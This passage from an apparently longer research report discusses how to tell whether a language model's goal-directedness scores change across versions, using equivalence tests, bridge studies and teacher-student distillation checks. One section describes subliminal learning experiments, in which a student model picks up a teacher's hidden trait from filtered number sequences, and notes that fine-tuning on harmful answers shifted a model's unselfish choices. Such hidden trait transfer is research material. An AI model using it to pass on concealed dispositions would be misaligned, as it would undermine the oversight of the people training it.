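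Luna's changed answers are probably mostly random. Huang sampled at a temperature of 1, and agreement was no higher after about three days (82.5%) than after about two weeks (85.7%), though the three-day comparison had only 126 answers. Huang did find drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose measured preference for whatever came first changed by 0.091 over seven weeks even though the model's identifier stayed the same. This drift is much less dramatic than the GPT-4o result, but such a preference matters in any test that always lists the goal-serving option first.

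### Showing that two versions are equivalent

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that nothing has changed, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose the old version succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and the new one in 70. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 22, so the test was too small to tell whether the success rate changed. A developer who wanted to report "no significant change" could make that result more likely by running fewer trials.

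An equivalence test requires evidence that the versions are alike. The tester chooses a margin in advance, for example 5 percentage points, and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The procedure combines two tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain of that size. Each test has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90%.

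If the true success rate p is the same for both versions, the number of independent runs needed per version is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from a power of 80%, which leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side. With a success rate of 80% and a margin of 0.05,

n = 8.57 × 0.32 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

With 1,100 runs per version, the interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so that difference has to be smaller than about 2.2 points to establish equivalence. With only 100 runs per version, the interval extends 9.3 points on either side, and even identical scores would not establish equivalence.

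Cutting the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many runs. The 80% power applies only if the versions are truly equal. If the new version is really 2 points worse, which is still within the margin, 1,100 runs will establish equivalence only about 54% of the time.

Eleven runs on each of 100 grids give less information than 1,100 independent runs, because a grid that is hard in one run will be hard in the others. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between differently worded versions of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled here too, the tester would need about 3,300 runs instead of 1,100. Testing both model versions on the same grids helps, because differences in grid difficulty then partly cancel out.

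An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan could show that the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the harmless copy on self-interest, but only with reasoning on.

Equal averages can hide opposite changes on different items. Suppose half of the grids are empty mazes and the other half contain a decoy:

| | Mazes | Grids with a decoy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
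| Old version | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| New version | 75% | 85% | 80% |

The averages would pass any equivalence test, although the new version gets lost more often and resists distraction better. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions did not change even though two of them clearly shifted.

*RADE* suggests a more sensitive statistic, the probability that a case has a different outcome under the new version:

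D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

D counts both gains and losses instead of letting them cancel, but it also counts random variation between runs. If a version succeeds in 80% of runs on every grid, two of its runs will have different outcomes 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The tester therefore has to run the old version twice and check whether D between versions is larger than D between those two runs. If it is, the tester can start by examining the items that changed most.

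### How to run a bridge study

In a bridge study, a tester runs the old and new systems, or the old and new tests, side by side. An example from educational testing shows why this is necessary. In 1986, reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of American pupils, appeared to fall implausibly fast. Researchers later gave the old and new test booklets to comparable groups of pupils and attributed much of the fall to changes in the booklets.

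For a language model, the procedure could look like this:

1. Start while the old version is still available. Record its identifier, system prompt, harness, reasoning setting and sampling temperature. Choose the margin and the items before looking at any results from the new version.
2. Run the old version twice on the same items. The difference between the two runs shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.
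3. Run the old and new versions in the same period and on the same infrastructure, alternating between them. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.
4. If the harness has changed too, run all four combinations of model and harness.
5. Repeat the capability subtasks on both versions, and include unpublished items and some that are hard enough for the new version.
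6. Compare the results item by item, with the anchors as the reference. Count refusals, format errors and unfinished runs separately.
7. Test for equivalence on the average and on each type of item. Then decide whether to keep the scale, adjust it or start a new one.

Invented results show why the fourth step matters:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 74% |
| New model | 70% | 82% |

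Comparing only the old model in the old harness with the new model in the new one would show a gain of 20 points, of which 12 come from the harness and 8 from the model. If the new model instead scored 90% in the new harness, the change of harness would add 20 points to its score and 12 to the old model's. The model's gain would then be 8 points in the old harness and 16 in the new one, so no single figure would describe the effect of the update.

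The results also determine whether the old and new scores can share a scale. If the anchors and the other items all shift by about the same amount in log-odds, the tester can attribute the shift to the model, provided that the reasons for trusting the anchors still hold. If a few items shift differently from the anchors, the tester can give those items new parameters and keep the old ones for the rest. If the anchors shift by different amounts, the old and new scores belong in separate series.

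A bridge study is impossible once the old model is gone. Everitt and colleagues queried all eight of their models through the developers' services in March and April 2025. Google has since shut down the Gemini 1.5 models, so outside researchers can't run those two on harder versions of the block tasks or find out whether the Gemini models' different order on the falling-tower test was a coincidence. The names of the three Gemini models in the study also include no dates, which makes it harder to tell exactly which versions produced the scores.

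Results for an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS-20B are easier to link across rounds of testing, because anyone who has kept the weights and the software can run the model again. Including a few open models in every round would provide a link that doesn't depend on when developers retire their models. If an open model's scores stay the same, they can show that the tasks and harness have stayed stable, but not what happened to a closed model between rounds.

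### What a student learns from its teacher

A student can copy its teacher's outputs without acquiring the teacher's disposition. Suppose a teacher measures each block four times because the readings are noisy, and the student learns from its transcripts. Both take four measurements per block and get the same score. If the tester then makes the readings much noisier, a teacher that measures in order to find the tallest blocks should take more readings, while a student that has only learned to write four measurement commands will still take four.

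Such a change of situation is a better test of what the student has learned than the original task. To interpret the result, the tester should also run the student's starting model and a control student that learned from a different teacher. If the student adapts like its teacher and the control student doesn't, this is good evidence that the disposition came from the teacher. If both students adapt, the starting model may already have had the disposition, or any similar training may produce it. The tester also has to repeat the subtasks on the student.

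No published study seems to have compared goal pursuit in a teacher and its student in this way. But there is evidence that training on outputs can change dispositions that the outputs don't obviously display. In Kaplan's study, training Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 harmful answers to medical questions made it give the unselfish answer to unrelated questions 31 percentage points less often.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs that contain no visible trace of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) and tests how robust the effect is. The teacher, a model with a system prompt about loving cats, continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers remove any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on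 the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in open-weight models. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

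They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested, but less so for closed ones, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains them.

It probably matters whether the teacher and student share a starting model. Nief and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues the hypothesis that making a network more likely to produce one token unavoidably makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated ones, so a number could carry a preference for an animal. If that is right, the effect should be weaker or absent when the teacher and student start from different weights, because different networks would link different tokens. A developer who distils a large model into a small one with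 its own starting weights would then have less reason to worry about hidden signals, but visible behaviour in the transcripts could still pass on a disposition.

A favourite animal is also very different from a tendency to persist or to resist distraction, so these experiments don't show that goal-directedness spreads in this way. They do suggest that removing every mention of a goal from the training data may not keep the student from acquiring it, and that a tester who leaves out the system prompt used in training could miss the effect.

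### Rules from education and medicine

Other fields have rules for rechecking a measure or product after a change. Under the American professional standards for educational testing, programmes that maintain a scale over time should check its stability periodically. These programmes regularly replace questions and link new tests to old ones through shared questions or comparable groups of test takers.

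Medical regulators deal with products that change after approval, which is closer to a model update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical software submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Changes outside the plan may require a new application.

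Something similar could work for goal-directedness scores. A developer and an evaluator could agree in advance that a new system prompt requires a short equivalence test, further post-training requires a bridge study, and a new base model requires a new validation. They would also set the margins at that point, so that nobody could choose them after seeing the results.

However, both comparisons fail in important ways. An AI evaluator may have only a few dozen related models to link two tests, where a testing programme may have thousands of students. One student's preparation rarely affects the other students, but a developer that trains on leaked items can change the scores of an entire model family at once. A new model release also changes the test taker and often the harness, whereas educational programmes mostly change the test while the population stays similar.

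The medical comparison depends on the manufacturer knowing about each change and having an outcome to check it against. If updated software detects tumours less accurately, biopsies can reveal the error. Goal-directedness has no such independent check, so passing the agreed tests would show only that scores had stayed stable on those tests. The scores could still have been biased towards one model family from the beginning. An outside evaluator may also learn about an update only after the scores have changed, unless the provider must announce it.
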